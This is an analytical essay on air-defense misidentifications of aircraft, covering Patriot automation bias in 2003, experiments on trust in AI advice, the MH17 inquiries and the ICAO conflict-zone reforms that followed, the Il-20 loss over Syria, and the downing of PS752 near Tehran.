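During the 1991 Gulf War, Patriot crews switched to automatic mode because Iraq was firing Scud ballistic missiles, which arrive too fast for people to manage each step of an engagement. There were reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but no losses. The Army was pleased with Patriot, although its success against the Scuds is still disputed. Over the next decade, the Army cut the crews' training and staffed them with less experienced soldiers.

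In 1992 Hawley reviewed research on automation for the Army's air defense school and concluded that relying on the automatic mode would lead to trouble. He made this case to the people who developed the system and its training, and wrote a paper to support it, but by his own account he "got nowhere". Twelve years later he gave the paper to the officer who had led the Army's inquiry into the shootdowns, and a specialist on the investigating team told him the paper had predicted everything that happened.

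Hawley's account presents him as vindicated, so it needs support from other sources, and there is some. According to his 2007 report, which drew on test records going back 20 years, a series of operational tests had already shown that Patriot misclassified tracks. Developers did not fully fix the fault, and crew training and operating procedures never took it into account. Patriot's IFF had a similar history. The Defense Science Board said it was puzzled that there had never been enough support to fix Mode 4's known faults properly.

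Hawley also concedes that specialists in human error can predict quite well what kinds of mistakes a system will cause, but not when or how many. A general who read his paper in 1992 would have learned that something would eventually go wrong with Patriot, which had just come through a war without shooting down a friendly aircraft. That helps explain why the Army kept the automatic mode, which it needed against missiles anyway, but not why it shortened the training of the people who were supposed to catch the computer's errors. The Army's own board later concluded that Patriot was too deadly a weapon for crews with so little training.

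### The Army and the Navy

The Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis can do much the same things, which makes them useful for comparing how the two services use automation. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, concluded that the Army's practices favored the machine's judgment and the Navy's favored the crew's.

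| | Patriot in the Army | Aegis in the Navy |
|---|---|---|
| Labeling tracks automatically | One automatic identification mode | Separate settings for IFF queries, labels and removing false tracks |
| Computer recommends, person fires | Semi-automatic mode | "Auto SM" setting |
| Computer fires unless a person stops it | Automatic mode | "Auto-Special" setting |
| Usual practice | Guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default | Several sailors work on identifying a track and can do so by hand even when the automation is on |
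| Training | Critics said it stressed "rote drills" | A 1991 manual warned that IFF equipment might be faulty |

The equipment did not dictate the Army's choices, since the Navy also had a fully automatic setting and treated it differently. But the missions also differed. In 2003 Patriot crews were waiting for ballistic missiles, for which some automation was unavoidable, while the sailors on the Vincennes had been watching aircraft.

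The 1991 manual is also a strange example of healthy skepticism. It told sailors that if time was short and they could not get the correct IFF response, which an airliner can never give, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". The Navy was still teaching this three years after it had shot down an airliner, and the Patriot's computer treated the Tornado in much the same way.

Kahn and colleagues present the Vincennes shootdown as a typical Navy failure, in which a crew rejected a correct answer from the machine. But Aegis had not identified the airliner, so the case is weak evidence that a navy that favors human judgment will distrust its computers. The Navy's approach also did not prevent later accidents. In December 2024, a month after the study appeared, the cruiser Gettysburg shot down a Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea (Fabey, *Investigation continues into friendly fire shoot-down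 of F/A-18 Super Hornet*).

There is little sign that the Navy's experience of 1988 influenced how the Army used Patriot. Army officers certainly knew that the Vincennes had shot down an airliner, and anyone could read the Fogarty report. But the Navy aimed its research on displays and teamwork at its own ships, and Hawley does not mention that research in his history of Patriot. The Defense Science Board's task force listed the 40 briefings it received in 2003 and 2004. Navy specialists gave several, on IFF and on sharing tracks, but no briefing title mentions the Vincennes. A session reviewing lessons learned by others covered two reports on the Iraq war and a briefing from a team that evaluated combat identification.

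It is also unclear how much a quick reading of the Vincennes case would have helped the Army. Fogarty thought that Captain Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's data. An Army officer could reasonably have concluded that crews should trust their computers more, which was the opposite of what Patriot crews needed. The broader lesson that did apply was that a crew needs a second, independent source of evidence, whether the first is a petty officer's shouted report or a symbol on a screen.

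### What the Army changed after 2003

The quickest change came from the Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations. After the second shootdown, it barred the Army units from firing, even in self-defense, without specific permission for each engagement. Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often arrives too soon for that, so the order more or less took Patriot out of the war. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles that Patriot had to stop, so the restriction was never tested. The Air Force still held the authority to fire in 2017.

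In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defense center, asked the Army Research Laboratory how crews could stay alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". In October, Hawley's team recommended that the Army redesign the operators' role so that soldiers, not the computer, made the final decision, and that it train more expert crews. The Defense Science Board recommended much the same, including practice on confusing scenarios with unbriefed surprises. It also recommended fixing Mode 4 and providing safe corridors for returning aircraft.

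The Army accepted much of this. It developed new software to fix many of the faults the war had exposed and added more oversight of decisions to fire. Instructors began to cover incidents like those of 2003 and to teach trainees how to question the computer's labels. Hawley thought the most important change was the acceptance that the system is not always right.

But he also found in 2017 that the Army had not made training much longer, and that soldiers still moved on to other jobs before they became proficient. Mistakes like those of 2003 still occurred during tests of new software, especially when events didn't follow the script. By the tests for lesson transfer, the Army knew the lesson and had adopted part of it. The software trials were a warning that the lesson might not hold in an emergency. They are better evidence than years without a shootdown because they recorded what crews did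 when faced with a confusing picture.

The British made smaller and more definite changes. The head of the RAF's Strike Command asked for an IFF check with a controller after every takeoff and a cockpit warning that would work in every kind of failure. The inquiry also recommended giving its full report to the American investigators and having British liaison officers follow up on what the Americans did. Militaries rarely arrange to share their lessons this way, and it was easier here because Britain and the United States were allies in the same war.

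### Experiments on trusting a machine

Researchers have used experiments to study how common automation bias is and who is prone to it, since two cases cannot show either. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), the largest of these experiments on identifying aircraft, surveyed about 9,000 adults, roughly 1,000 each in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and Britain.

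Participants had to decide whether a pictured airplane belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's, using a guide to its features. They practiced five times with feedback and then did ten real rounds, with 10 seconds to answer in the easier ones and 7 in the harder ones. After answering, they usually received advice from a "team member". The researchers described this adviser as either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and as either extensively tested and trained or still in training. They decided at random whether the advice was right. Participants could then keep or change their answer.

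People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds in which they got advice. When the advice came from AI, the rate was about 20% for those with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with a little more, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this to mean that complete beginners distrust AI, people with slight knowledge trust it too much, and people with more knowledge come closer to the right level of trust. Confidence in one's own ability also mattered. Participants who got every practice round wrong followed AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those with perfect scores.

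The curve shows who relies more on advice, but not whether that reliance is excessive, because changing an answer may correct a mistake as easily as cause one. The participants also did barely better than chance in practice, averaging 2.65 correct answers out of five when guessing would have produced 2.5. Anyone who was guessing had good reason to listen to an adviser with extensive training.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. This time they separated good advice from bad. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the airplane against the guide, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 3.9% of the time, and the survey group did so 9.0% of the time.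 The estimated rates were about 8% and 18% when the researchers counted only rounds in which the AI was wrong and adjusted for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

So the cadets were less than half as likely to be misled. The researchers suggest military education may be the reason but say they cannot prove it. The cadets also differed from the public in other ways that might explain the gap. They were much better at the task, getting 77% correct in practice against the public's 52%, although adjusting for this did not remove the gap. All of them attended an American academy, while the public sample came from nine countries. They took the survey three years later, when AI was more familiar. They were also more skeptical of AI, since more of them disagreed than agreed that it is generally more accurate than people, while the public leaned the other way.

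Kahn and colleagues also report that the two groups rejected correct AI advice at nearly equal rates, 44.4% for cadets and 45.1% for the public. They conclude that people were much more likely to ignore good advice than to follow bad advice. This conclusion is doubtful because the 44.4% seems to include cadets who answered correctly, heard the AI agree and kept their answer. The calculation for cadets uses 516 rounds, which is about the number of easier rounds in which 236 cadets would have received any AI advice, including advice that agreed with them. The finding about bad advice does not have this problem, because it counts only people who switched from a right answer to a wrong one.

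An older laboratory study, *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System* (Wang, Jamieson and Hollands, 2009), came closer to the problem of a silent IFF. In a simulation, 24 participants identified targets using an aid that could confirm a friend but otherwise reported only "unknown". The researchers varied the aid's reliability and told half of the participants how reliable it was. Those participants adjusted their decisions to the aid's reliability better than those who had to work it out from experience.

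A Patriot crew in 2003 would similarly have needed to know how often friendly aircraft failed to answer. Exercises had shown that this was common. If the crew had known that, the Tornado's silence would have seemed much less alarming.

### From a survey to a missile battery

These participants were not in danger and could not kill anyone by answering carelessly. They had a shorter time limit than the Patriot crew that fired on the Tornado, but missing it had no consequences. The cadets earned a small amount of course credit for about 12 minutes of work. A Patriot crew may watch a quiet screen for most of a day before anything happens, and Hawley considers it unrealistic to expect people to stay alert for that long.

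The order of events also differed. In the aircraft surveys, people looked at the airplane and committed to an answer before they received any advice, so following the AI when it disagreed meant changing their answer. The Patriot crew saw the computer's symbol first and had almost nothing to compare it with. That probably makes it harder to disagree with the machine, so the surveys may understate how readily a crew would follow it.

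The survey's adviser was also wrong in about half of the rounds, while Patriot was usually right about ballistic missiles. This difference matters because a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues quote, found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with aids that were constantly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. An operator who has never seen the system fail gets no practice in noticing failures. Improving a system can therefore make its remaining errors harder to catch, unless operators practice with failures in training.

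The surveys also tested only whether people follow bad advice, not whether they step in when a machine acts by itself, which was the problem in the F/A-18 case. They tested individuals, while the Army's training, rules and habits all pushed its crews in the same direction. A cadet who is careful with an anonymous algorithm in a survey might behave differently after a year in a unit that teaches soldiers to trust the system without question. The experiments are good evidence that people check a machine better when they can do the task themselves and have been told how reliable it is, but they do not show how often a crew in combat will fail to check.

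### Whether approving a launch is control

In *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), the international relations scholars Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts argued from the history of air defense that decades of automation had gradually reduced operators to approving or vetoing what a computer proposed, often in very little time, and that militaries had come to regard this as normal without really debating it. In their view, operators control such a system only if they understand how it selects targets and where it tends to fail, know enough about the surrounding situation, and have the time and ability to question its output.

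The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had training that did not focus on false alarms, was cut off from the wider air picture, and had a minute to question a label that its instructors had taught it to trust. A person launched the missile but added very little to the computer's decision. Hawley writes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated. American policy requires human control, but he says nobody has clearly defined it, and it can amount to "having a warm body" at the console.

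People who were not following a computer's label have misidentified aircraft too. Soviet commanders decided for themselves that KAL 007 was a spy plane. In 1994, two American fighter pilots flew up to a pair of Black Hawks in daylight and mistook them for Iraqi helicopters. The crew of the Vincennes misreported accurate data. Removing the computer would bring back errors of this kind, and people would have to try to stop ballistic missiles manually. Despite his criticism, Hawley still wants a high level of automation against large missile attacks, because operators who interfere too much could be overwhelmed.

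This reply is right that human judgment is not a safe standard for judging machines, but that does not show that a person's approval makes a system safe. The Soviet commanders and the F-15 pilots also lacked a reliable picture of what was flying nearby, which is one of the things Bode and Watts say a person needs. These requirements apply to anyone who has to decide whether to fire, with or without a computer.

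The cases cannot show whether people or computers make fewer mistakes, because nobody has counted how many harmless aircraft each correctly left alone. A direct line to someone who knew whether any friendly aircraft were returning to Ali Al Salem would have helped the soldiers who fired on the Tornado. They had no such line, although they had a minute, which was enough time to ask.

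## MH17 in 2014 and the turn to closing airspace

On July 17, 2014, at 16:20 local time, a missile from a Buk, a Soviet-designed air defense system, destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 (MH17) over eastern Ukraine. The Boeing 777 was flying from Amsterdam to Kuala Lumpur at 33,000 feet, and all 298 people aboard died. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado in 2003 could reach its headquarters only through a neighboring battery. The Buk crew may have had even less contact with anyone who knew what aircraft were overhead.

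Ukraine's army was fighting separatists of the self-declared Donetsk People's Republic (DPR). Photographs and videos from that day show a single Buk launcher crossing separatist territory on a truck the DPR had seized from a local company. A van and a military jeep escorted it, but the images show no search radar or command post.

### A launcher on its own

A typical Buk battery has a command post, a search radar, six launchers and a loading vehicle, according to Kyiv Post's *Buk is powerful, flawed weapon*. The search radar finds aircraft, the crew in the command post judge what each one is, and a launcher fires at the target it is given.

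Each launcher also has its own radar. Corporal Frisk (2014) explains in *The Buk and MH17* that launchers in an earlier system, the Kub, depended on one radar vehicle, so losing that vehicle left the whole battery without radar. A Buk launcher can fight alone. Its radar searches the sector it faces, and the operator picks an echo on the screen, locks the radar onto it, illuminates it and fires. The missile steers toward the reflection, as the S-200 missile did over the Black Sea in 2001.

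*Buk Missile System Lethal, But Undiscriminating* (2014), an Aviation Week article reposted on Grams Luftfartsblogg, describes this as a last-ditch mode for launcher operators, who have less training than the command post crew. The mode also bypasses most of the system's means of identifying a target.

| | Full battery | Launcher alone |
|---|---|---|
| View of the sky | All around | Only the sector in front |
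| IFF | Full query system, probably updated to civil standards | Can only confirm a friend |
| Recognizing the type of aircraft from its echo | Special modes in the search radar | Not available |
| Knowledge of other traffic | The command post usually has a good idea of local air activity | Whatever somebody tells the crew |

The launcher's own IFF system can only confirm that an aircraft is friendly, according to War on the Rocks, a defense website. This crew would therefore have received no reply from MH17, just as it would have received none from a Ukrainian bomber.

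The crew still had some information about the aircraft's height and speed, since a launcher has to measure a target's movement to hit it. Both suggested an airliner. Aviation Safety Network's *Unlawful Interference Boeing 777-2H6ER 9M-MRD, Thursday 17 July 2014* lists two Ukrainian military aircraft shot down in the region in the preceding days, a Su-25 attack jet and an An-26 turboprop transport. Those types normally fly much lower than 33,000 feet. But Ukraine also had Il-76 jet transports, which can cruise at about that height, so height and speed alone could not rule out a military aircraft.

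### What the inquiries established

The Dutch Safety Board, which investigates accidents without assigning blame, took over the civil investigation from Ukraine and ran it under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, ICAO's rules on who investigates an air accident and what they publish. According to *Buk surface-to-air missile system caused MH17 crash*, the Board's summary of its 2015 technical findings, a Buk warhead exploded above and to the left of the cockpit, hundreds of fragments went through the front of the plane, and the plane broke up in the air. The investigators ruled out a bomb on board and a missile from another aircraft. They narrowed the launch site to 320 square kilometers and left the exact spot to the criminal investigation.

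The Joint Investigation Team (JIT), made up of police and prosecutors from the Netherlands, Australia, Belgium, Malaysia and Ukraine, ran that investigation. To find out where the launcher had come from, the team listed 15 features visible in the images from July 17 and 18, such as markings, dents and one wheel without spokes, and compared them with 2,481 other pictures of Buk launchers. Only one launcher had all 15, and it belonged to Russia's 53rd Anti-Aircraft Missile Brigade, according to the Dutch Public Prosecution Service's court statement, *Investigation into the main scenario* (2020).

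In November 2022, the District Court of The Hague found that the missile came from a farm field near Pervomaiskyi, in territory the DPR held (*Transcript of the MH17 judgment hearing*, 2022). Photographs of the smoke trail taken in two towns gave lines of sight that crossed beside the field. A separatist fighter, known in court as M58, saw the launch and then a launcher with one missile missing. A crew member's body contained a fragment with a bow-tie shape found in only one type of Buk warhead. The court convicted Igor Girkin, Sergey Dubinskiy and Leonid Kharchenko in absentia and sentenced them to life in prison for their part in obtaining, moving or deploying the launcher. It acquitted a fourth man, Oleg Pulatov.

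The crew that shot down MH17 almost certainly fired at it and not at another aircraft. Pulatov's lawyers had proposed that a Ukrainian Buk fired at an Air India plane and hit MH17 instead, much as a missile aimed at a drone hit an airliner behind it in the Siberia Airlines disaster. The judges rejected the idea because the Air India plane was out of range and the launcher's radar beam would have pointed away from MH17, leaving the missile no reflection to follow. According to Interfax-Ukraine's *No military aircraft flying above eastern Ukraine at same time as MH17*, radar data showed three other airliners in the area, the closest 33 kilometers from MH17, and no military aircraft, so there was no warplane that the missile could have been meant for.

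### Why the crew fired

Nobody outside the launcher's crew and its commanders knows why they fired. The explanation that they mistook MH17 for a military aircraft is an inference from what other people said and did afterward.

The inference has good support. *Everything You Need to Know About the MH17 Trial* (The Moscow Times, 2021) reports that about 30 minutes after the crash, Kharchenko told Dubinskiy by phone that "we have already brought down a 'Sushka'", slang for a Sukhoi combat aircraft. Separatist social media accounts and a Russian television channel reported that the DPR had shot down a Ukrainian transport plane. When it became clear the plane was an airliner, Russian and DPR sources began to blame Ukraine. M58 remembered joy in the field at first, then horror.

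A Sukhoi and a transport plane are very different aircraft, so at least some of the people who reported the shootdown were probably guessing. None of these statements came from the crew. The court concluded that the crew believed the target was military and that the shootdown "must have been an error". But the judges noted that the case file did not establish what the crew did, who ordered the launch or why.

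The JIT did no better. The Public Prosecution Service's *JIT MH17 strong indications that Russian president decided on supplying Buk* (2023) says that investigators had the names of three officers of the 53rd Brigade, described as crew members or their supervisors, but could not confirm that the officers were involved. Without the crew, investigators could not find out what the crew's assignment was or what information it had. The launcher's limits therefore explain how a mistake could happen, but they don't prove that the crew wanted better evidence and couldn't get it, because somebody may have told them to fire at the next aircraft that came into view.

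Prosecutors doubted that an intercepted call about an approaching aircraft led to the launch. At 16:18 a man told a separatist commander, Igor Bezler, that a "bird" was flying his way, too high to see behind the clouds. The call ended only 47 seconds before the estimated launch time, and a Ukrainian training manual gives at least two and a half minutes for bringing a launcher from standby to full readiness. The crew could have used the warning only if the launcher was already at full readiness, when enemy radar systems can detect it. Investigators found no sign that the warning reached the crew, and it may have been about a Singapore Airlines jet that was also nearby. Even if the crew had received the warning, it would not have identified the aircraft for them.

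The evidence also conflicts on whether the separatists expected airliners. Prosecutors argued in *Prosecution recommends life imprisonment for downing of MH17* (Public Prosecution Service, 2021) that it was widely known in the defendants' armed group that the airspace was open and passenger planes were crossing it. But Design World reported that separatists' social media posts just after the crash suggested they had assumed airliners were avoiding the area. Both may be true of different people. The crew had come from Russia with the launcher, according to a Dutch police summary of the court's findings. They may have known less about local air traffic than the fighters who guarded them. A crew that thought airliners were avoiding the area would have seen any high-flying aircraft as probably military.

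Russia denies any part in the shootdown and says that no Russian Buk launcher was in eastern Ukraine, a position it has kept despite rulings against it in 2025. Its defense ministry called the images of the launcher fakes and said that the missile, built in 1986, had gone to a unit in Soviet Ukraine, as Sputnik (2022) reported. Almaz-Antey, the Russian state company that makes the Buk, calculated a launch site near the village of Zaroshchenske. The Dutch court gave the calculation no weight because Almaz-Antey had not disclosed enough of its method for other experts to check it. The judges also found that material from the Russian authorities had repeatedly turned out to be forged or showed clear signs of tampering. Even a genuine delivery record from the 1980s would not account for the pictures of the launcher, the intercepted calls about moving it, or the smoke trail.

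ICAO now uses MH17 in training. A slide in its *Historical context* labels the shootdown a "deliberate action" and that of Iran Air 655 a misidentification. The Dutch judges saw the two descriptions as compatible, since a missile crew could fire deliberately at a target it had misidentified.

### The open airspace above 32,000 feet

The Dutch Safety Board's second finding concerned Ukraine and the airlines. From late April 2014, separatists had been shooting down more and more military aircraft, and Ukrainian authorities said long-range weapons had been used in two cases. The Board recorded that on July 14 Ukraine barred civil flights below 32,000 feet over the area. Three days later, MH17 was flying 1,000 feet above that limit.

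A limit at that height protects airliners from shoulder-fired missiles and guns, which cannot reach nearly that high. It does little to protect them from a Buk, which can hit aircraft at up to about 72,000 feet. The Safety Board found that Ukraine imposed the limit for military reasons and had enough reason to close the whole airspace as a precaution.

Between July 14 and 17, 61 operators from 32 countries were still sending flights through the airspace over eastern Ukraine, and 160 airliners crossed it on the day of the crash before Ukraine closed it. With that much civil traffic, and no military aircraft visible on radar when MH17 was hit, an unidentified track at 33,000 feet was far more likely to be an airliner than a threat. A missile crew in contact with air traffic controllers could have known this.

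Most airlines assumed that a country would close its airspace if it was dangerous. Tjibbe Joustra, the board's chairman, said that almost all operators flew the route because "nobody thought civil aviation was at risk", according to DW's *Dutch report*. But some carriers had already accepted longer flights and higher fuel bills to avoid eastern Ukraine, The Independent reported, while Malaysia Airlines had made no additional risk assessment.

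The board found that countries at war rarely close their airspace. Tim Wuerfel, an airline captain, suggests some reasons in Aviation Week's *How To Keep Civil Flights Safe In Conflict Zones*. Governments want to keep trade and travel going, they earn fees from planes that fly over, and a closure can look like weakness, so the country with the most power to protect airliners may be the most reluctant to close its airspace.

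### ICAO's task force and its warning website

On July 29, 2014, twelve days after the crash, ICAO and organizations representing airlines, airports and air traffic services announced a task force on conflict zones. ICAO later defined a conflict zone as airspace where fighting or a heightened military alert might endanger civil aircraft. By December the task force had drawn up a program of 12 activities, including guidance on judging risks and a central system for sharing warnings. The Dutch Safety Board's *Flying over conflict zones* (2019) follows what became of this work.

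In April 2015, ICAO began a one-year trial of the Conflict Zone Information Repository, a website where any government could post warnings about its own or another country's airspace. The site was meant to allow warnings about other countries because a government at war might not issue its own, but some members disliked this most. They worried about the politics of one state calling another's airspace unsafe, asked how ICAO would check submissions, and disagreed about what counted as a conflict zone.

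To satisfy them, ICAO sent each warning first to the country it concerned, which had 72 hours to respond. The An-26 went down over eastern Ukraine on July 14, 2014, three days before MH17. Even if the rule had existed then and another government had submitted a warning as soon as it heard about the An-26, Ukraine's 72 hours would have used up nearly all the time before MH17 was shot down.

After some early postings, governments submitted less and less. In March 2017 ICAO decided to turn the site into a list of links to national websites, but governments supplied very few links, and ICAO closed the list at the end of the year. Citing a survey of airlines, ICAO said they could now get enough information elsewhere. Wuerfel blames the countries that objected to anyone else publishing hazards in their airspace. ICAO's explanation is partly true, because American and European authorities were by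 then publishing their own warnings. But the objections began at the start, before those alternatives had been shown to work, and the 72-hour rule shows that ICAO had to give way to the objecting countries.

The risk manual was less contentious because it named no country. ICAO first issued it in November 2016 as a restricted document, based on guidance from a security working group that predated MH17. It became Doc 10084 in April 2017. The second edition, in May 2018, was public and included more on surface-to-air missiles, and a third came out in 2023. The manual explains how governments and airlines should assess the danger of a route over or near a conflict zone. It is only advice, and the 2018 edition did not specify when a government should close its airspace.

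ICAO also began to tighten its binding rules. From November 2018, governments needed procedures for passing threat information to airlines based in their country. Changes due in November 2020 would require a state with a conflict zone to publish a warning, and would require air traffic authorities to assess hazardous activities. The amendments took so long partly because ICAO's 192 member states had different interests.

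### The 2019 check

The Safety Board made eleven recommendations in 2015. Four years later it reported on their results, based partly on a survey that 12 governments and 36 airlines answered.

The airlines had changed most. Twenty-eight of the 36 said they had taken steps to get better information about conflict zones, and 29 had access to information from their national intelligence services. Of the 12 governments, nine had taken new steps to help airlines, but only five shared threat information with foreign carriers. The countries and companies were a small selection describing their own conduct, so their answers are better evidence of what had become normal among cautious airlines than of practice worldwide.

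The most useful new warnings came from outside the countries at war. The United States, Britain, France and Germany published advice or bans for their own airlines, and carriers elsewhere read them too. EU governments shared intelligence every quarter, and the European Aviation Safety Agency published a bulletin when those governments rated an area high risk. The advice sometimes conflicted. In 2018, for example, the American warning for Mali covered the whole country, while the European risk rating applied only to the east.

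There had been almost no progress on closing airspace. The board found no country other than Ukraine that had restricted flights over its territory because of an armed conflict there. Ukraine's ban now covered the conflict zone and a buffer at least 120 kilometers wide around it, to allow for the missiles' range. The board wanted ICAO to press other governments to act, but ICAO considered that inappropriate because each state is sovereign over its airspace.

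The board also found that the new arrangements worked better for long wars than for new or suddenly escalating ones. News of an abrupt change still spread through informal contacts, so an airline might not hear in time to reroute its flights.

### What keeping away gives up

The US Navy's experimental displays and ICAO's 1990 manual, Doc 9554, were meant to help crews recognize airliners. After MH17, the aim was to keep airliners out of their range. The Safety Board addressed its eleven recommendations to ICAO, governments, airlines and the airlines' trade association, and did not ask any military to change how its crews identify aircraft. ICAO started revising Doc 9554, but in 2019 it expected to finish in 2020, two years after publishing the new risk manual.

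The change made sense partly because nobody could retrain the crew when investigators could not name it and Russia denied sending one. Avoidance also works whatever the cause, since an airliner hundreds of kilometers away is safe from a mistaken crew, a malicious one and a missile that has lost its target. An airline can stay away without any military's permission.

But a detour doesn't help a flight that has to take off or land in the country concerned, and someone has to recognize the danger first. It also doesn't make an air defense crew less likely to make a mistake, and in one respect it may make matters worse. When airliners leave an area, a larger share of the remaining aircraft are military, so a crew that knows this has more reason to treat an unidentified track as hostile. That is reasonable if no airliners remain. But if one misses the warning, or if the crew wrongly believes the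 airspace is closed, the next airliner is in greater danger than it would have been in ordinary traffic.

The two approaches are compatible. Wuerfel wants airlines to avoid dangerous airspace, but he also proposes that ICAO's audits examine each country's safeguards against misidentification and that aircraft makers discuss better identification with militaries. One advantage of using ICAO's audits is that they already exist, but ICAO has little authority over military units.

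### The Russian Il-20 over Syria

Some aircraft cannot avoid a conflict zone because their work is there. On the night of September 17, 2018, Israeli F-16s attacked targets near Latakia, on the Syrian coast. Syria's air defenses fired back, and an S-200 missile hit a Russian Il-20, a four-engined reconnaissance plane returning to Russia's nearby air base, killing all 15 people aboard.

Syria and Russia were allies in the same war, and the Syrians were using a Soviet-made missile system, but a common enemy and related equipment did not ensure that they recognized the Il-20 as friendly. Russia's defense ministry blamed Israel, saying that it had given only about a minute's warning and that its jets had used the larger plane as cover. Israel denied this, saying that its jets were already back in Israeli airspace when the missile struck and that the Syrians had fired indiscriminately.

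Neither account explains why the Syrian crew did not know where their ally's plane was. A week later, Russia's defense minister, Sergei Shoigu, promised Syria more modern S-300 missiles, along with automated control systems that would ensure its command posts could identify Russian aircraft. The promise strongly suggests that Syrian crews could not yet do this reliably. Militaries that use weapons from the same manufacturer do not share IFF keys or an air picture unless they arrange to, and a military may hesitate to give an ally its keys in case the enemy obtains them.

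It is less certain that the crew mistook the Il-20 for an Israeli jet. Russian officials pointed out that the Il-20 reflects far more radar energy than an F-16, so a missile fired at a jet could have turned toward the larger plane, as in the Siberia Airlines disaster. In that case, the Syrians needed to know before firing that the Il-20 was nearby, and the Russians at the base it was returning to could have told them.

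## Ukraine International 752 in 2020

In January 2020, a missile crew near Tehran fired on Ukraine International 752, an airliner that a military office had cleared to leave. The crew, that office and the air traffic controllers all worked for the same government, whereas protecting the Il-20 would have required two allied militaries to share an air picture.

On January 3 an American drone strike killed Qassem Soleimani, a general in the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), the branch of Iran's armed forces that protects its system of government. At about 2:00 a.m. on January 8, Iran fired some 22 ballistic missiles at two bases in Iraq that housed American troops. It expected a counterstrike, so it put its air defenses on their highest alert and positioned mobile missile launchers around Tehran. Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 (PS752), a Boeing 737 bound for Kyiv, took off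 from the city's Imam Khomeini airport at 6:12, almost an hour late. An IRGC missile hit it less than three minutes later, and all 176 people aboard died.

For three days Iranian officials denied that a missile had hit the plane. Then they admitted it and blamed human error.

### Forty-three seconds

The launcher was a Tor-M1, a Russian-made vehicle that carries its own search radar, tracking radar and missiles. It can hit aircraft up to 16 kilometers away and 6 kilometers high. Iran's accident investigators described what the launcher's crew did in a final report in March 2021, and Global Affairs Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021) examines that account claim by claim.

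According to the final report, the crew moved the launcher 100 meters at 4:54 for tactical reasons and did not realign its direction system with north. From then on, the operator's display was wrong by 105 degrees. The launcher stayed on "standby" until 6:07, five minutes before PS752 took off.

The operator detected the airliner at 6:13:56. At 6:14:19 he tried to report it to a Coordination Center, which was supposed to check targets and give permission to fire. The message did not get through, and it does not appear in the center's recordings. At 6:14:39 he fired anyway, although IRGC procedure did not allow an operator who could not reach the center to shoot. An earlier report, the Civil Aviation Organization of Iran's *PS752 Accident Investigation* (2020), describes a chain of four links: the heading error, the lost message, the wrong identification and the launch without permission.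 According to the report, the crew would not have targeted the airliner if any one of them had been missing.

The first warhead exploded at about 6:14:56 and cut off the plane's transponder signals, but the plane flew on and the launcher's radar stayed locked on it. The operator saw the target still on its path and fired a second missile at 6:15:09. Military experts told the Canadian team that crews commonly fire two missiles in quick succession and then check the result. This operator checked after the first missile, which gave him another 30 seconds to reconsider what he was shooting at. The launcher guides its missiles by radio, so he could probably also have stopped the missile in flight by cutting off the guidance. The launcher indicated that the second missile had failed, although video appears to show it exploding. The plane crashed at 6:18:23.

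General Amir Ali Hajizadeh, who commanded the IRGC's aerospace force, said the operator had "10 seconds to decide". According to Iran's own timeline, 43 seconds passed between detection and launch. That is still very little time, and less than the Patriot crew had in 2003, but the operator waited only 20 of those seconds for an answer.

### The heading error

If the operator's display were a clock face with the launcher in the middle and north at 12, an error of 105 degrees would turn everything clockwise by three and a half hours. An airliner at 5 o'clock flying toward 10 o'clock would appear at half past eight, flying toward half past one. A plane leaving an airport southeast of the launcher would therefore look like one arriving from the southwest, the direction of Iraq, and heading for Tehran.

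The real figures come from the 2020 Iranian report, which put the error at 107 degrees. Using the final report's figure of 105 degrees would shift the displayed directions by only two degrees.

| | In reality | On the display |
|---|---:|---:|
| Direction from the launcher to the airliner | 143° (southeast) | 250° (west-southwest) |
| Airliner's course | 309° (northwest) | 56° (northeast) |
| Course that would take it straight over the launcher | 323° | 70° |
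| Difference between the last two | 14° | 14° |

(The report's text gives the false course as 52 degrees, but Janes noticed that its map says 56, which is what the addition produces.)

The heading error made the airliner seem to come from a different direction, but it really was flying almost straight at the launcher. If the operator had known that the approaching object had just left the airport, he would have had an obvious harmless explanation for it.

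An error in the launcher's north alignment does not affect distance, speed, height or climb, so the display should have shown these correctly. The operator nevertheless took a climbing 737 for a cruise missile. The Canadian team could not find out how precisely this launcher displayed height, so he may not have seen the climb clearly. The alignment error may also have affected what he expected to see. Launchers often guard an assigned sector of sky, and if his seemed to face Iraq, he would have expected anything in it to be an attack.

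### What the Canadian team accepted and doubted

The Canadian team, made up of government officials with access to classified intelligence, accepted the core of Iran's account. They concluded that the operator had probably mistaken the airliner for a threat and that a misaligned launcher was consistent with the system's specifications. They found nothing to contradict the claim that he fired without permission, and no evidence that anyone had planned or ordered the shootdown. If communications failed, they thought an overloaded network was a more likely cause than jamming. Kathy Fox, who chaired Canada's Transportation Safety Board, also called the misidentification "a plausible explanation", according to Canadian Aviator's *TSB Pans Iran’s Missile Strike Report*, but said Iran had provided no evidence for it.

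The team was less satisfied with the explanation of how the heading error came about. A Tor would normally drive 100 meters under its own power, and such systems don't usually need realignment after a short move. A trip on a trailer with the power off could more easily have caused the error. But the launcher had reached the area around midnight, so an error already present on arrival would have gone unnoticed for six hours. The team also found it hard to believe that a crew on the highest alert had left its launcher on standby for more than an hour.

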